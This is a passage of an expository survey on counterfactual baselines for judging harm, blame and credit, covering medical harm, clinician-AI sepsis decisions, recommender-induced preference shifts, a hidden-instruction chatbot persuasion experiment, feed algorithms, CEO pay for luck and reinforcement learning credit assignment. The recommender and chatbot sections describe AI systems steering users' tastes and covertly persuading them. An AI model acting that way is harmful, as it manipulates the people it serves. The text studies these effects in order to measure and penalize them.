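The default matters at least as much as the theory of causation. For the model with three hidden traits, the table shows how many of 100 patients each choice harms, first under three different default actions and then under the definition of Beckers and colleagues.

| What the doctor gives | Default: nothing | Default: Treatment 1 | Default: Treatment 2 | Causal definition, default utility of a cure |
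|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 30 | 40 | 46 |
| Treatment 1 | 0 | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| Treatment 2 | 10 | 16 | 0 | 20 |

A default action causes no harm when compared with itself, and whichever of the two treatments is the default appears less harmful than the other. If a hospital could choose the default after a patient died, it could always choose one that cleared it of causing harm.

Beckers and colleagues consider "nothing" a poor default because a doctor who treats no one would then harm no one, and withholding care would look better than Treatment 2. The criticism is fair for anyone who wants only to minimize harm. The agent that Richens and colleagues describe also values survival, so it would prefer Treatment 2 to no treatment unless λ were above 3. But at a λ of 100, as in the dosing experiment, it would let 50 patients in 100 die of the disease rather than give a drug that kills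 20.

The 2022 papers also disagree about standard care. Suppose a doctor follows the guidelines and prescribes a drug, and the patient has a rare allergic reaction far worse than the illness. Beckers and colleagues argue that the obvious default action is the one the guidelines recommend. The doctor took that action, so comparing it with the default would show no harm, even though the drug clearly harmed the patient. Richens and colleagues reply that a default is only a point of comparison, not a statement of what the doctor ought to have done. They would compare the prescription with no drug to judge whether it hurt the patient, and with the guidelines to judge whether the doctor was negligent.

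On this view, the wording of the question and people's duties usually determine the default. Suppose a doctor whose guidelines require Treatment 1 gives a patient nothing, and the patient dies. The default is Treatment 1, so the expected harm is 0.6, the chance that the patient was not resistant to it. A passing bystander with no duty of care who also does nothing causes zero harm, because the bystander's default is to do nothing. Promises work in the same way. A shop clerk who withholds golf clubs that a customer has paid for does harm, but someone who decides against giving a friend a set does not.

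A default utility can depend on what a person is used to. In an example from Beckers and colleagues, medication keeps a patient stable at a utility of 0.5, while surgery either cures the patient fully, for a utility of 1, or kills them, with probability p. If the default is full health, the medication causes a harm of 0.5 and the surgery an expected harm of p, so surgery is less harmful whenever p is below 0.5. If the patient has lived with the medication for years and the default is 0.5, the medication causes no harm and the surgery an expected harm of 0.5p. Minimizing harm then means avoiding the surgery, even though the patient's prospects are the same.

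People with opposing interests will want different defaults. Beckers and colleagues imagine a system that reads brain scans more accurately than doctors but misses one patient's operable tumor. The patient dies, and the family and the hospital agree that a human would probably have caught the tumor. The family compares the death with the outcome this patient would have had with a human reader. The hospital says that using the system was the best policy, so only outcomes possible under that policy are relevant. Neither definition of harm determines which default is right, and both sets of researchers leave that choice to whoever applies the definition.

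Beckers and colleagues review a debate about precision medicine in which the same choice is easy to overlook. Dawid and Senn defend the usual rule of treating a patient if the average effect is positive. Mueller and Pearl want to give extra weight to patients who would die if treated and recover if not. Their rule amounts to subtracting λ times the harm from the average effect, with no treatment as the default. If λ is zero, the two rules are the same.

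### When a clinician and an AI treat the patient together

Treatment usually involves many decisions, and more than one agent may make them. Stelios Triantafyllou and colleagues study this in a simulator of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In each round, an AI recommends one of eight treatments, and a clinician accepts it or chooses another. Treatment succeeds if the patient survives 20 rounds or leaves the hospital earlier.

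Suppose the AI recommended treatment C and the patient died. An investigator changes the recommendation to treatment E, reruns the case with the same chance events and finds that the patient would probably have lived. The difference is the total counterfactual effect of changing the recommendation. It does not establish that E was the better treatment, because recommending E might have alarmed the clinician, who would then have intervened with a treatment better than either.

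Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Agent-Specific Effects*, measure the part of the effect that runs through the clinician by comparing three versions of the case:

1. The AI recommends E, and everyone responds as they naturally would. The investigator notes what the clinician does from then on.
2. The AI recommends C, as it really did. The investigator notes what the AI does from then on.
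3. The AI recommends C and later repeats its actions from the second version, while the clinician repeats those from the first.

The clinician-specific effect is the difference between the patient's chances in the third version and what really happened. In that version the patient never receives E because of the AI's changed recommendation, so any improvement must come through the clinician's changed behavior.

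Standard methods for tracing an effect along paths in a causal graph use only two versions of events, and Triantafyllou and colleagues show how these methods can give wrong results. Suppose a clinician ignores the AI's recommendations and takes over whenever the patient is in critical condition. A different recommendation could change the patient's condition, and therefore when the clinician takes over, but one path-based measure always gives this clinician an effect of zero. An adjusted measure corrects this error but can give a positive effect to a clinician who never overrides the AI.

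### One decision in a failed treatment

A later paper, *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024), splits the total effect of an action into a part that occurs through the agents' responses and a part that occurs through the environment, which here is the patient's body. In one simulated case, the clinician followed the AI's advice at step 10 and put the patient on mechanical ventilation, and the treatment failed. If the clinician had overridden the AI and given vasopressors, which raise blood pressure, the treatment would have had an 82% chance of success.

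| Treatment at step 10 | What the AI and clinician do afterwards | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|
| Ventilation | What they really did | 0 |
| Ventilation | What they would have done after vasopressors | 0.374 |
| Vasopressors | What they would have done after vasopressors | 0.82 |

The first increase, 0.374, is the effect through the agents and makes up 45.6% of the total. The second, 0.446, is the effect through the patient's condition and makes up the other 54.4%.

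The order of the steps matters. One could instead begin by giving vasopressors while the AI and clinician keep to their original actions. That also measures an effect through the patient, but Triantafyllou and colleagues found in another experiment that this effect and the effect through the agents need not add up to the total. This is because a drug and a change in later care may work only in combination. The method in the table adds the drug last, so it counts any such joint effect as part of the effect through the patient's condition.

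Triantafyllou and colleagues divide the agents' part between the AI and the clinician using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages what each agent adds over every order in which the agents could join. The AI received the larger share. They suggest using the result to assign blame. The clinician could be expected to foresee what vasopressors do to a patient, but perhaps not how an unfamiliar AI would respond to the change. The clinician would then bear 73.5% of the blame for the decision, which excludes the 26.5% of the effect that ran through the AI's later recommendations.

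This case was not unusual. In the first paper, the researchers found 9,197 single changes that would have raised the chance of success in failed treatments by at least 80 percentage points. Even when the clinician had fairly high trust in the AI (0.6), nearly 40% of such changes to the AI's actions had a clinician-specific effect above 0.75. For those, the clinician's response could account for nearly all of the improvement. The later paper examined 8,728 changes in 600 failed treatments. As the clinician's trust rose, the share of the effect running through the clinician fell, reaching zero when the clinician never overrode the AI, as one would expect of a sound measure. When the researchers measured the two agents' effects separately, the sum differed from the combined effect by as much as 95%, so they needed a rule for dividing the combined effect between the agents.

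An agent can also respond to a change without passing on any of its effect. In a gridworld test, a language model told two simulated workers which objects to deliver and where. The researchers forced one worker to pick up a green object instead of a pink one, and the language model changed its instructions to match. They still attributed the agents' share of the effect entirely to the worker, because the language model couldn't move anything itself.

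### An assumption that could hide the harm

Records of what happened don't determine these quantities, just as they didn't for the cup and the lorry. Triantafyllou and colleagues assume that the chance events behind each state and action are independent of one another. They also assume noise monotonicity, which means that the possible values of each variable can be ranked so that more "luck" never produces a lower-ranked value, whatever the circumstances. A patient who is luckier than another under one treatment is then at least as lucky under every other.

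This assumption is compatible with any set of probabilities, so data can't refute it, but the two treatments show how it may be false. Half of patients die untreated and 20% die on Treatment 2. Under noise monotonicity, that 20% must be the unluckiest patients, who would all have died untreated too. Treatment 2 would then harm nobody, although in the model of Richens and colleagues it kills 10 robust patients in every 100. The assumption could still hold if the simulator recorded allergies as part of the patient's condition, because the assumption applies only to the randomness that remains once the condition is known.

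Triantafyllou and colleagues tested how much such mistakes matter in a simpler environment where they knew the true causal model. Six agents moved through a graph and tried to spread out evenly by the end. Small errors in the estimates of how the agents behave had little effect. Assuming a wrong ranking of the actions could lead to large errors, although exactly reversing the correct ranking did not.

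### Responsibility for what an agent could have prevented

*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) also uses the Shapley value to divide responsibility for an outcome, but it compares what the agents did with the best they could have done to prevent the outcome, rather than with a default action.

In their example, two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction and will collide unless at least one of them stops. If the first car brakes, it fails to stop with probability 0.2. The second fails with probability 0.6. Neither brakes, and they crash. For each group of cars, Mu and Najib keep that group's behavior as it was, let the others do their best to avoid a crash, and calculate its probability:

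- If both cars behave as they did, it is 1.
- If only the first does and the second brakes, it is 0.6.
- If only the second does and the first brakes, it is 0.2.
- If both brake, it is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12.

The first car's responsibility is the average of what its behavior adds to the risk of a crash when the other car brakes and when it doesn't, or (0.6 − 0.12)/2 + (1 − 0.2)/2 = 0.64. The second car's is (0.2 − 0.12)/2 + (1 − 0.6)/2 = 0.24. The first car bears more because it had the better chance of stopping. The two figures add up to 0.88. Nobody is responsible for the remaining 0.12, which is the risk that the ice would have caused a crash however carefully both cars drove. This method therefore gives background change its own share, which Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility does not.

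This standard works well when every agent had a realistic chance to do better. It is demanding for a clinician, who would be held responsible for giving any treatment worse than the best available one, even if no guideline recommends that best treatment.

Mu and Najib also model ideal agents that know how responsibility will be assigned and weigh it against their rewards. They show how to compute a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can do better by changing only its own strategy, for agents that want to reach or avoid certain states.

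Suppose the cars at the junction are such agents, and each gains 0.1 in time by not braking, loses 1 if fully responsible for a crash, and cares about nothing else. The first car always brakes, because braking avoids a responsibility of at least 0.48. This lowers the second car's responsibility for not braking to 0.08, which is less than the value of the time saved, so the second car doesn't brake. The risk of a crash falls from 1 to 0.2, but it would fall to 0.12 if both cars braked.

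## Recommender systems and users whose preferences change by themselves

A recommender system chooses which posts, videos or products to show each person, usually to keep them engaged. People's tastes and opinions also change for reasons unrelated to the system. Someone who watched travel videos in January and watches cooking videos in June may have changed because of the recommendations, or because they moved into a flat with a better kitchen. If we measured the system's effect by comparing the two months, we would attribute the change to the system in either case.

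The question matters because a system that learns to maximize engagement over many sessions has an incentive to move users toward tastes that are easier to satisfy, for instance because more content exists for them. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) proposed a way to estimate such shifts before deploying a system, and to penalize the system for causing them.

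### Learning how tastes change from logs

A platform has records of what it showed each user and what the user chose, but it can't observe the preferences behind those choices. Carroll and colleagues represent a user's preferences at time t as a vector uₜ and the item the user chooses as a vector xₜ. The item's value to the user is xₜᵀuₜ, which is high when the two vectors point the same way. They also assume a rule for how preferences lead to choices:

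P(user chooses x) ∝ P(x in the feed) · exp(β xᵀuₜ)

Users are more likely to choose an item if the feed contains more of it or if they value it more. The number β sets how consistently they choose the items they value more.

A neural network takes a user's past feeds and choices and outputs a probability distribution over the user's next preferences. The choice rule turns this distribution into a prediction of the next choice, and training adjusts the network until its predictions match the logged choices. The network thus learns how preferences tend to change after different feeds, even though its training data don't include preferences.

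To predict the effect of a new recommender, the researchers simulate a feed from it, simulate the user's choice, add both to the history and repeat. They can also estimate what a user would be like now if a different recommender had served them from the beginning. To do this, they infer the user's starting preferences from later choices and then run the simulation forward with the other recommender.

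This is a weaker counterfactual than replaying a visit with the same random numbers, because it recovers only the starting preferences and redraws every later chance event. Suppose a friend gets a user into jazz in the third week. The simulated history begins with the user's old tastes and leaves out the friend, so the interest in jazz appears only in the real history. The method then attributes the change to the recommender, which gives the recommender an incentive to show the user less jazz.

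### Safe shifts and the penalty

Carroll and colleagues name a few "safe shifts" that they are willing to trust and flag large departures from them, rather than trying to define which changes in taste are bad. One option, which they call very crude, is to trust only the user's initial preferences. This is a starting-state baseline, and a system that followed it strictly would try to stop people's tastes from changing.

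The other option is natural preference shifts, the changes that would happen without the system's interference. Ideally, these would be the changes in a user who knew about all the available content and could choose freely from it. No such user exists, so the researchers approximate having no recommender with one that picks content at random. This random recommender serves the same purpose as the inaction baseline in a gridworld.

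The deviation measure is how much less the user would have valued the chosen items if their preferences had followed the safe shift, vₜ:

D = Σₜ E[xₜᵀuₜ − xₜᵀvₜ]

Subtracting this distance from engagement for both safe shifts and rescaling gives the reward at each step:

reward = xₜᵀuₜ + ν₁ xₜᵀu₀ + ν₂ xₜᵀnₜ

Here u₀ is the user's initial preferences, nₜ is what their preferences would naturally have become, and ν₁ and ν₂ are weights. The system therefore does best by recommending items that the user likes now, would have liked at the start, and would have come to like anyway.

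In the experiments, preferences and items are directions on a circle, and an item's value is the cosine of the angle between the two. Suppose a user started at 130°, would naturally have drifted to 80° and now likes content at 270°. An item at 270° is worth 1 by the user's current preferences, −0.77 by their initial ones and −0.98 by their natural ones. With both weights at 1, these values add up to a reward of about −0.75. If the user had stayed at 130° and chosen an item there, the reward would have been 1 + 1 + 0.64 = 2.64.

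### Results with simulated users

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, whose true preferences they could check. The users started with preferences near 130° and gradually adopted ones that their feeds made convenient to hold. The researchers made users choose more consistently when their preferences were near 80°, and much more consistently near 270°, so a recommender could get the most engagement from users near 270°.

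With a random feed, users' preferences drifted mostly toward 80°. A recommender trained for long-run engagement drove them to 270°. A myopic recommender, which considers only the next choice, pushed them the same way but less strongly. The table shows the total value of the chosen items over ten steps, measured by each set of preferences.

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences | Sum |
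|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-run, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-run, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the long-run recommender had the highest engagement and the worst scores by the other two standards. The penalty reversed this and reduced engagement by about 30%. The higher sum is unsurprising, because the penalized recommenders were trained to maximize it.

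The method still worked without access to true preferences, which is a more informative result. A long-run recommender trained entirely on the learned model of users reached a sum of 15.52 when the researchers scored it with true preferences, close to the 16.05 in the table.

The learned model was less accurate about the long-run recommender without a penalty, which was the one that most needed checking. It estimated that recommender's value by natural preferences at 2.05, when the true figure was −1.09. It still ranked that recommender below the penalized one, but a designer relying on the estimate would have thought the users had stayed much closer to their natural path than they had. The error probably arose because the logs came from recommenders that chose content at random or nearly so, which left the model with little data on users whom a system had pushed hard in one direction. On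 real platforms, the natural path would instead be the harder one to estimate, because the logs come mostly from systems that pursue engagement.

### A random feed also changes people

Even in the simulation, the preferences of users with a random feed moved away from their starting point. On a real platform, a random sample of posts would reflect whatever people upload most, so a few prolific accounts could shape what counts as a natural change in preferences. Many people would probably also stop using a platform that showed them random posts. The simulated users couldn't leave, because they had to choose something at every step.

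Researchers who study whether platforms amplify certain content face the same choice of baseline. They most often use a feed that shows the newest posts first, but some use another recommender, random recommendations or no platform at all (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024, *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*). Comparing with the newest-first feed measures the effect of ranking, while comparing with no platform also includes the effect of whatever people would have done with the time instead.

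### When the standard of judgment changes too

The 2024 paper is about what a system should aim for when it can change the preferences by which people judge it. It extends the MDP with a cognitive state θ, which covers anything that affects a person's evaluations, including beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, and the system's actions can change θ as well as the outside world. The natural reward evolution is the probability distribution over sequences of θ that would result if the system always took the no-op. A policy influences the person if it leads to a different distribution.

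In one example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. At first, Bob rates being shown them at −100 and being left alone at 10. If the system shows him the theories, he becomes a believer and rates further ones at 100. Over three steps, a system that adds up the ratings Bob gives at each step gets −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 for converting him and 30 for leaving him alone. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained for long-run engagement have essentially this objective.

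One remedy is to judge each action by the reward functions the person would have had naturally:

maximize E[Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ | no-ops) · R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)]

Left alone, Bob would never have become a believer, so the system gets no credit for pleasing a believer and leaves him alone. But the same objective leads to bad influence in other examples:

- Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would be unhappy as one. He wouldn't pursue it by himself, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If the assistant did nothing, he would keep the ambition, so the objective rewards the assistant for turning him into a poet and keeping him one, however miserable he becomes.
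- Clickbait pleases a trusting reader more than news does, but it leaves the reader disillusioned. With news as the no-op, the reader would have stayed trusting. The objective therefore scores every piece of clickbait as a trusting reader would, and the loss of trust never lowers the score.

In both examples, the baseline describes a person the system has never affected, but the system is dealing with someone it has already affected. Carroll and colleagues also consider forbidding any departure from the natural evolution, but in most of their examples the only policy this allows is doing nothing. Another of their proposals allows influence only if the policy scores at least as well as inaction under every reward function the person could come to have. That protects Bob, but it can also rule out everything except inaction. They compare eight objectives and find that each one either permits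 undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical.

They also show that the mathematics alone can't separate good influence from bad. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and she doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise, but once she has exercised, she is glad of the nudges. Her ratings have exactly the same structure as Bob's, yet many people would approve of the trainer and object to the conspiracy theories.

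### Removing drift with a control group

A learned model of users depends on assumptions about how people choose and how their tastes develop. A randomized experiment can measure a system's average effect without those assumptions, but researchers have to expose real people to the system. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, used such an experiment to measure a chatbot's effect on views about universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone.

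They recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use a chatbot platform they had built. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for the next eight weeks:

- 1,422 people used a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue briefly against their existing view on basic income whenever the topic fitted the conversation.
- 1,106 people, the control group, used the unmodified chatbot.
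- 632 people also used the unmodified chatbot, then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income in the final survey.

The experiment ran in August and September 2026, before the US midterm elections, and opinions would have drifted during those weeks without any persuasion. Economic news could have changed people's minds. People who give an extreme answer also tend to give a milder one when asked again, because extreme answers are partly due to chance. The chatbot always argued against a person's existing view, so this drift toward the middle would look like persuasion in a before-and-after comparison.

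Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so the same drift should occur in all of them. If people in the control group move 4 points away from their original view and people with the persuasive chatbot move 5, the chatbot's effect is 1 point, whatever caused the other 4.

The hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations on a three-question scale, compared with 0.36 for one open conversation. On a single question about paying every adult $1,500 a month, these effects are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the smaller figure runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the result on that question alone is consistent with no effect. The three-question scale is more precise, but its interval also starts at about zero.

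The effect was small partly because the topic seldom came up. After five weeks, only a third of the people with the persuasive chatbot had had a conversation that mentioned basic income. The researchers then added suggested conversation topics and an economics news story to the platform, which raised the share to 60%. They made these changes in every group, so comparing the groups also removes any effect the news itself had on opinions.

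Rarity is only part of the explanation. Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of 0.068 standard deviations for people who had a persuasive conversation because of the group they were in, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose earlier chats offered the most openings for the topic had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those whose chats offered the fewest, but they were no more persuaded. The hidden arguments were also shorter, with a median of 54 words per conversation in sentences naming basic income, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

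A control group works only if the groups stay comparable. Here, about 81% of people in each group answered the final survey. If many people had quit because the persuasive chatbot annoyed them, those who remained would have differed from the people in the control group, and this could have caused the difference in opinion.

### Effects that the control group doesn't reveal

Because the control group also used a chatbot, the experiment measures the added effect of the hidden instruction, not the overall effect of chatbots on political opinion. If the unmodified chatbot also changes people's views, it does so in every group, so subtracting the control group's result removes that effect along with the effect of the news.

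The result is also an average, which can hide opposite effects, as with the visitor and the vase. The chatbot may have persuaded eleven people in a hundred and moved ten the other way.

The results don't include effects on people outside the study. A participant might repeat the chatbot's argument to a spouse, whose opinion no survey records. If the spouse were in the control group, that group's average opinion would shift too, and the measured effect would shrink. And if a company gave such an instruction to a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, newspapers and politicians might respond to the change in opinion or to the discovery of the instruction, a response that an experiment with 1,422 people can't reproduce.

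How long the effect lasts is also unknown, because Velez and colleagues cancelled a planned follow-up survey after finding only a small initial effect.

### Switching a feed on and switching it off

The starting point matters in experiments on social media. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of research on how opinions spread, describes two experiments published in 2023 that changed people's Facebook and Instagram feeds. One reduced posts from politically like-minded sources and the other reduced reshared posts, but neither made opinions less polarized. According to Bocconi University, turning off Facebook's algorithm during the 2020 US election had no measurable effect on political attitudes. These results don't rule out that the algorithm had influenced people's politics before the experiments began.

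In 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned nearly 5,000 active US users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks (*The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, 2026). Users who moved from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important and 5.5 points more likely to call the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Moving from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect.

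The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activist accounts, and according to Nature Asia, switching it off did little to change whom they followed. A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a person follows, so people who switched to it still saw posts from accounts the algorithm had led them to follow.

Switching off a feed thus counts the algorithm's earlier effects as background change, the same weakness the stepwise inaction baseline has in the open-door case. Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism* points out that the earlier experiments couldn't determine whether the algorithm had already shaped people's views. The users who began with a chronological feed come closer to the right comparison, but they may differ from other users in ways that make them easier or harder to influence, and many had probably seen the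 algorithmic feed before.

Other researchers have changed the ranking without the platforms' help. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* describes an experiment with 1,256 US users of X. According to the summary in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025), showing people more posts with anti-democratic attitudes and partisan animosity increased their hostility toward the other party, and showing them fewer reduced it.

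*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) compared five alternative rankings with the default rankings on three platforms. It involved 9,386 users over six months around the 2024 US election, and the alternatives reduced an index of polarization, according to Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*. A platform needs this comparison to decide whether to change its ranking. The comparison doesn't show how polarized the users would have been without the platforms, because the control group was using them too.

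Assigning individual users to groups also misses how they affect each other through the feed. Early clicks help determine which posts become popular, and popular posts then reach everyone, including the control group. A trial in the AEA RCT Registry, due to end in March 2027, will instead randomize between parallel versions of a news feed. If each version ranks posts only by its own users' clicks, researchers can compare whole feeds, including how users affect one another within each. People assigned to different versions can still talk to each other outside the feed.

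## Executives and learning agents rewarded for luck

In *Are CEOs Rewarded for Luck?* (2001), Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan used the world oil price to test whether companies pay executives for changes in profit that would have happened anyway. The oil price raises and lowers an oil company's profits, and no single executive controls it. Changes in the price therefore resemble an experiment that economists can't run, in which chief executives are randomly assigned to good and bad years, as researchers assign users to feeds.

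### How economists measure pay for luck

The method has two stages. The first estimates how a company's value moves with the oil price, and the second estimates how pay moves with the part of the value that the oil price predicts:

ln(value) = a + δ · ln(oil price) + controls

ln(pay) = b + β · ln(predicted value) + controls

Here β is roughly the percentage by which pay rises when oil prices raise the company's value by 1%. If boards ignored this kind of luck, β would be 0. For comparison, economists also regress pay on the company's actual value, which mixes luck with everything else.

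Bertrand and Mullainathan studied the 51 largest US oil companies from 1977 to 1994. *Are Energy Executives Rewarded For Luck?* (Davis and Hausman, 2018) reports their estimates of how strongly executive pay responded to changes in company value as 0.38 for changes generally and 0.35 for changes due to oil. Pay therefore seemed to respond about as much to luck as to changes in value generally. But the second estimate has a standard error of 0.17, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.68, from almost no pay for luck to nearly twice the general rate. Bertrand and Mullainathan also found pay for luck using other measures, and less of it in better-governed companies. They concluded that some executives had gained control over their own pay.

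Davis and Hausman repeated the oil study with 78 companies and their top five executives from 1992 to 2016. They estimated the response of pay to company value at 0.29 for changes in value generally and 0.19 for changes due to oil, with a standard error of 0.05. The difference was not statistically significant. Oil's effect on pay was larger where more insiders sat on the board, and pay rose more when oil prices rose than it fell when they fell. These estimates are more precise, but they still depend on the history of a single price over 25 years.

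Other researchers define luck as the average performance of a company's industry, so they can study every industry. Daniel, Li and Naveen (2020), in *Symmetry in Pay for Luck*, regressed each company's stock returns on industry and market returns. They called the predicted part luck and the rest skill. They estimated that, for a company of median risk, an extra percentage point of return raised the chief executive's annual pay by about $13,000 if it came from luck and about $16,600 if it came from skill.

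One study mainly tested the widely accepted claim that companies reward good luck more than they punish bad luck. It reproduced the earlier result, but the asymmetry disappeared in data from 2002 to 2014 and after small changes to the method. Of more than 200 versions of the analysis, under 3% showed a statistically significant asymmetry. The study found none in poorly governed companies either. This is strong evidence against a general asymmetry, but not against the finding that executives are paid for luck.

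Evidence on governance is also mixed. *Relative Performance Evaluation, Pay-for-Luck, and Double-Dipping in CEO Compensation (Digest Summary)* (Danis, 2015) describes a study in which chief executives were paid for luck or for beating their rivals, whichever paid more. The pattern was stronger in companies with strong governance, the opposite of what Bertrand and Mullainathan's explanation suggests.

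In these studies, "skill" is whatever the luck factors don't explain. If lightning burns down one company's warehouse, the loss counts as poor skill because the rest of the industry didn't share it. Daniel and colleagues also assume that skill averages zero within each industry, so if every executive in an industry makes a good decision in the same year, the gain is mistaken for luck.

### The informativeness principle

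Companies could remove much of this luck from pay, and a standard result in economics implies that they should. Bengt Holmström and Steven Shavell published the result independently in 1979. In *Moral hazard and observability* (Holmstrom, 1979), an employer can't see how hard an agent works and must base pay on results, which also depend on chance. The paper proves that any further information about the agent's action, however imperfect, can make both sides better off.

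Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, his Nobel lecture, states the condition precisely. Let e be the agent's effort, x the measured result and y some additional signal. The signal is worthless for setting pay if the probabilities factor as

f(x, y | e) = g(x | e) · h(y | x)

The second factor doesn't contain e, so once the employer knows x, the signal y adds no information about effort. If the probabilities don't factor this way, pay should depend on y as well.

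In Holmström's insurance example, careful customers have fewer break-ins, but their care doesn't affect how much a burglar takes. Whether a break-in happens is evidence of how careful the customer was, but the size of the loss adds no further evidence, so the insurer should charge a fixed deductible and pay the rest of the loss.

The signal can also be something the agent has no influence over, such as rivals' profits. If a company's profits rise by 12% while its rivals' rise by 10%, most of the 12% probably came from conditions that all the companies shared. Relative performance evaluation pays the manager for the difference of 2 percentage points, which exposes the manager to less risk without weakening the incentive to work.

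In Holmström's model, the employer ties pay to results to give the agent an incentive, not to settle who deserves credit. The employer already knows that the contract will make the agent work hard, but still pays less after a result more typical of low effort, because otherwise the agent would have no reason to work hard.

### Reasons to leave luck in

Filtering seems to be uncommon in practice. Bongioanni, Pellegrino and Shen note in *Crushing the Competition* (2025) that companies often report using relative performance evaluation, yet managers' pay correlates little with competitors' performance. Economists have offered several explanations for this besides executives controlling their own pay.

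Holmström advises against fully removing oil prices from oil executives' pay, because that would distort investment and other important decisions. Executives can't control the price, but they can decide how much their company depends on it. Suppose an executive drills more wells before a price rise. A filter that separately estimates each company's sensitivity to oil prices would count much of the resulting gain as luck, even though the executive's decision produced it.

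High oil prices may also make executives' work more valuable, so companies might pay for more of it, just as they hire more workers and buy more equipment. When Davis and Hausman controlled for the number of employees and capital spending, their oil estimate fell from 0.19 to 0.13, so this explanation accounts for only part of the effect.

A third explanation is that companies raise pay in good years to stop rivals from hiring their executives away. This is less convincing for oil and gas, where companies hire few executives from outside the industry. ECGI's *There is value in collaboration* lists other explanations. One is that executives can offset the risk through their own investments, which would reduce the benefit of filtering it out of their pay.

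Relative pay can also give managers a reason to worsen the results of the rivals they are compared with. Bongioanni and colleagues note that economic theory predicts more aggressive competition, such as lower prices. That may be good for customers. But Holmström points out that coworkers who are compared with one another may stop cooperating or agree to slack off together. The comparison stops measuring background change once the agent can influence it, as with the robot that blocked its own path to lower its penalty.

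### A learning agent that repeats a lucky action

Like a company board, a reinforcement learning program often has difficulty telling whether a good result came from an action or from luck. The program tries an action, receives a reward and becomes more likely to repeat the action if the reward was high, even if the reward came from luck. Finding which actions contributed to the reward is known as the credit assignment problem.

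Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, give a simple example. The agent chooses X = 0 or X = 1 while somebody tosses a fair coin, with U = 1 for heads and U = 0 for tails. The reward is

Y = 100U + X

| | Tails | Heads |
|---|---|---|
| Agent chooses 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Agent chooses 1 | 1 | 101 |

Choosing 1 is always better by exactly 1 point. But if the agent tries each action once, with a new toss each time, there is a one in four chance that it gets 100 for choosing 0 and 1 for choosing 1, so the worse action appears 99 points better. Because the coin gives rewards a standard deviation of about 50, the agent would have to try each action about 20,000 times for the true difference to be twice the standard error of the estimated difference.

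The usual remedy is a value baseline. This is a number to subtract from the reward, not a state of the world to compare with. The program estimates V(s), the average total reward it can expect from state s, and reinforces an action in proportion to

total reward from now on − V(s)

V(s) doesn't depend on which action the agent takes, so subtracting it leaves the average direction of learning unchanged. In the coin example, if the agent chooses each action half the time, V is 50.5, and subtracting it halves the variance of the updates. But an agent that chooses 0 and gets heads still receives 100 − 50.5 = 49.5, which reinforces the worse action.

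The result is much better if the agent sees the coin before choosing. The value is then 100.5 after heads and 0.5 after tails, and subtracting it leaves 0.5 for choosing 1 and −0.5 for choosing 0. A value baseline can therefore remove luck that is already visible in the state, but it can't remove later luck or identify what caused the reward. If a machine gives a reward of 1 or 0 at random whatever the agent does, the baseline is 0.5, and the agent's action still gets 0.5 of credit after every win.

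### Subtracting rewards the agent can't influence

If the program can observe luck that comes later, it can remove that luck from the reward afterwards. Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen developed a method for this in *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2018). One of their motivating examples is a mobile phone network whose controller is penalized for every customer with a slow connection. The penalty depends heavily on how many people are using their phones, which the controller can't change.

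They split the state into an outside part, o, and a part the agent can influence, c. The outside part has to develop in the same way whatever the agent does:

P(o′ | o, c, a) = P(o′ | o)

Here o′ is the outside part at the next step and a is the agent's action. They also assume that the reward is a sum of two parts:

r = r_out(o) + r_in(o, c, a)

The total of r_out is the same under every policy, so a policy that maximizes r_in also maximizes the full reward. The program can therefore train on r_in and ignore r_out.

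When nobody knows in advance which parts the agent can't influence, the method searches the data for combinations of state variables whose next values the agent's actions don't help predict. It then regresses the reward on these combinations and trains the agent on the rest of the reward. The regression resembles the first stage of the pay studies. In the coin example, if the program records the toss, the regression predicts 100.5 after heads and 0.5 after tails, so the agent is trained on 0.5 or −0.5, depending on its action.

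Removing the outside reward doesn't always reduce the variation. The variance of the total return falls only if

Var(R_out) + 2 Cov(R_out, R_in) > 0

where R_out and R_in are the two parts of the total return. If the parts tend to offset each other, the remaining reward can vary more than the original.

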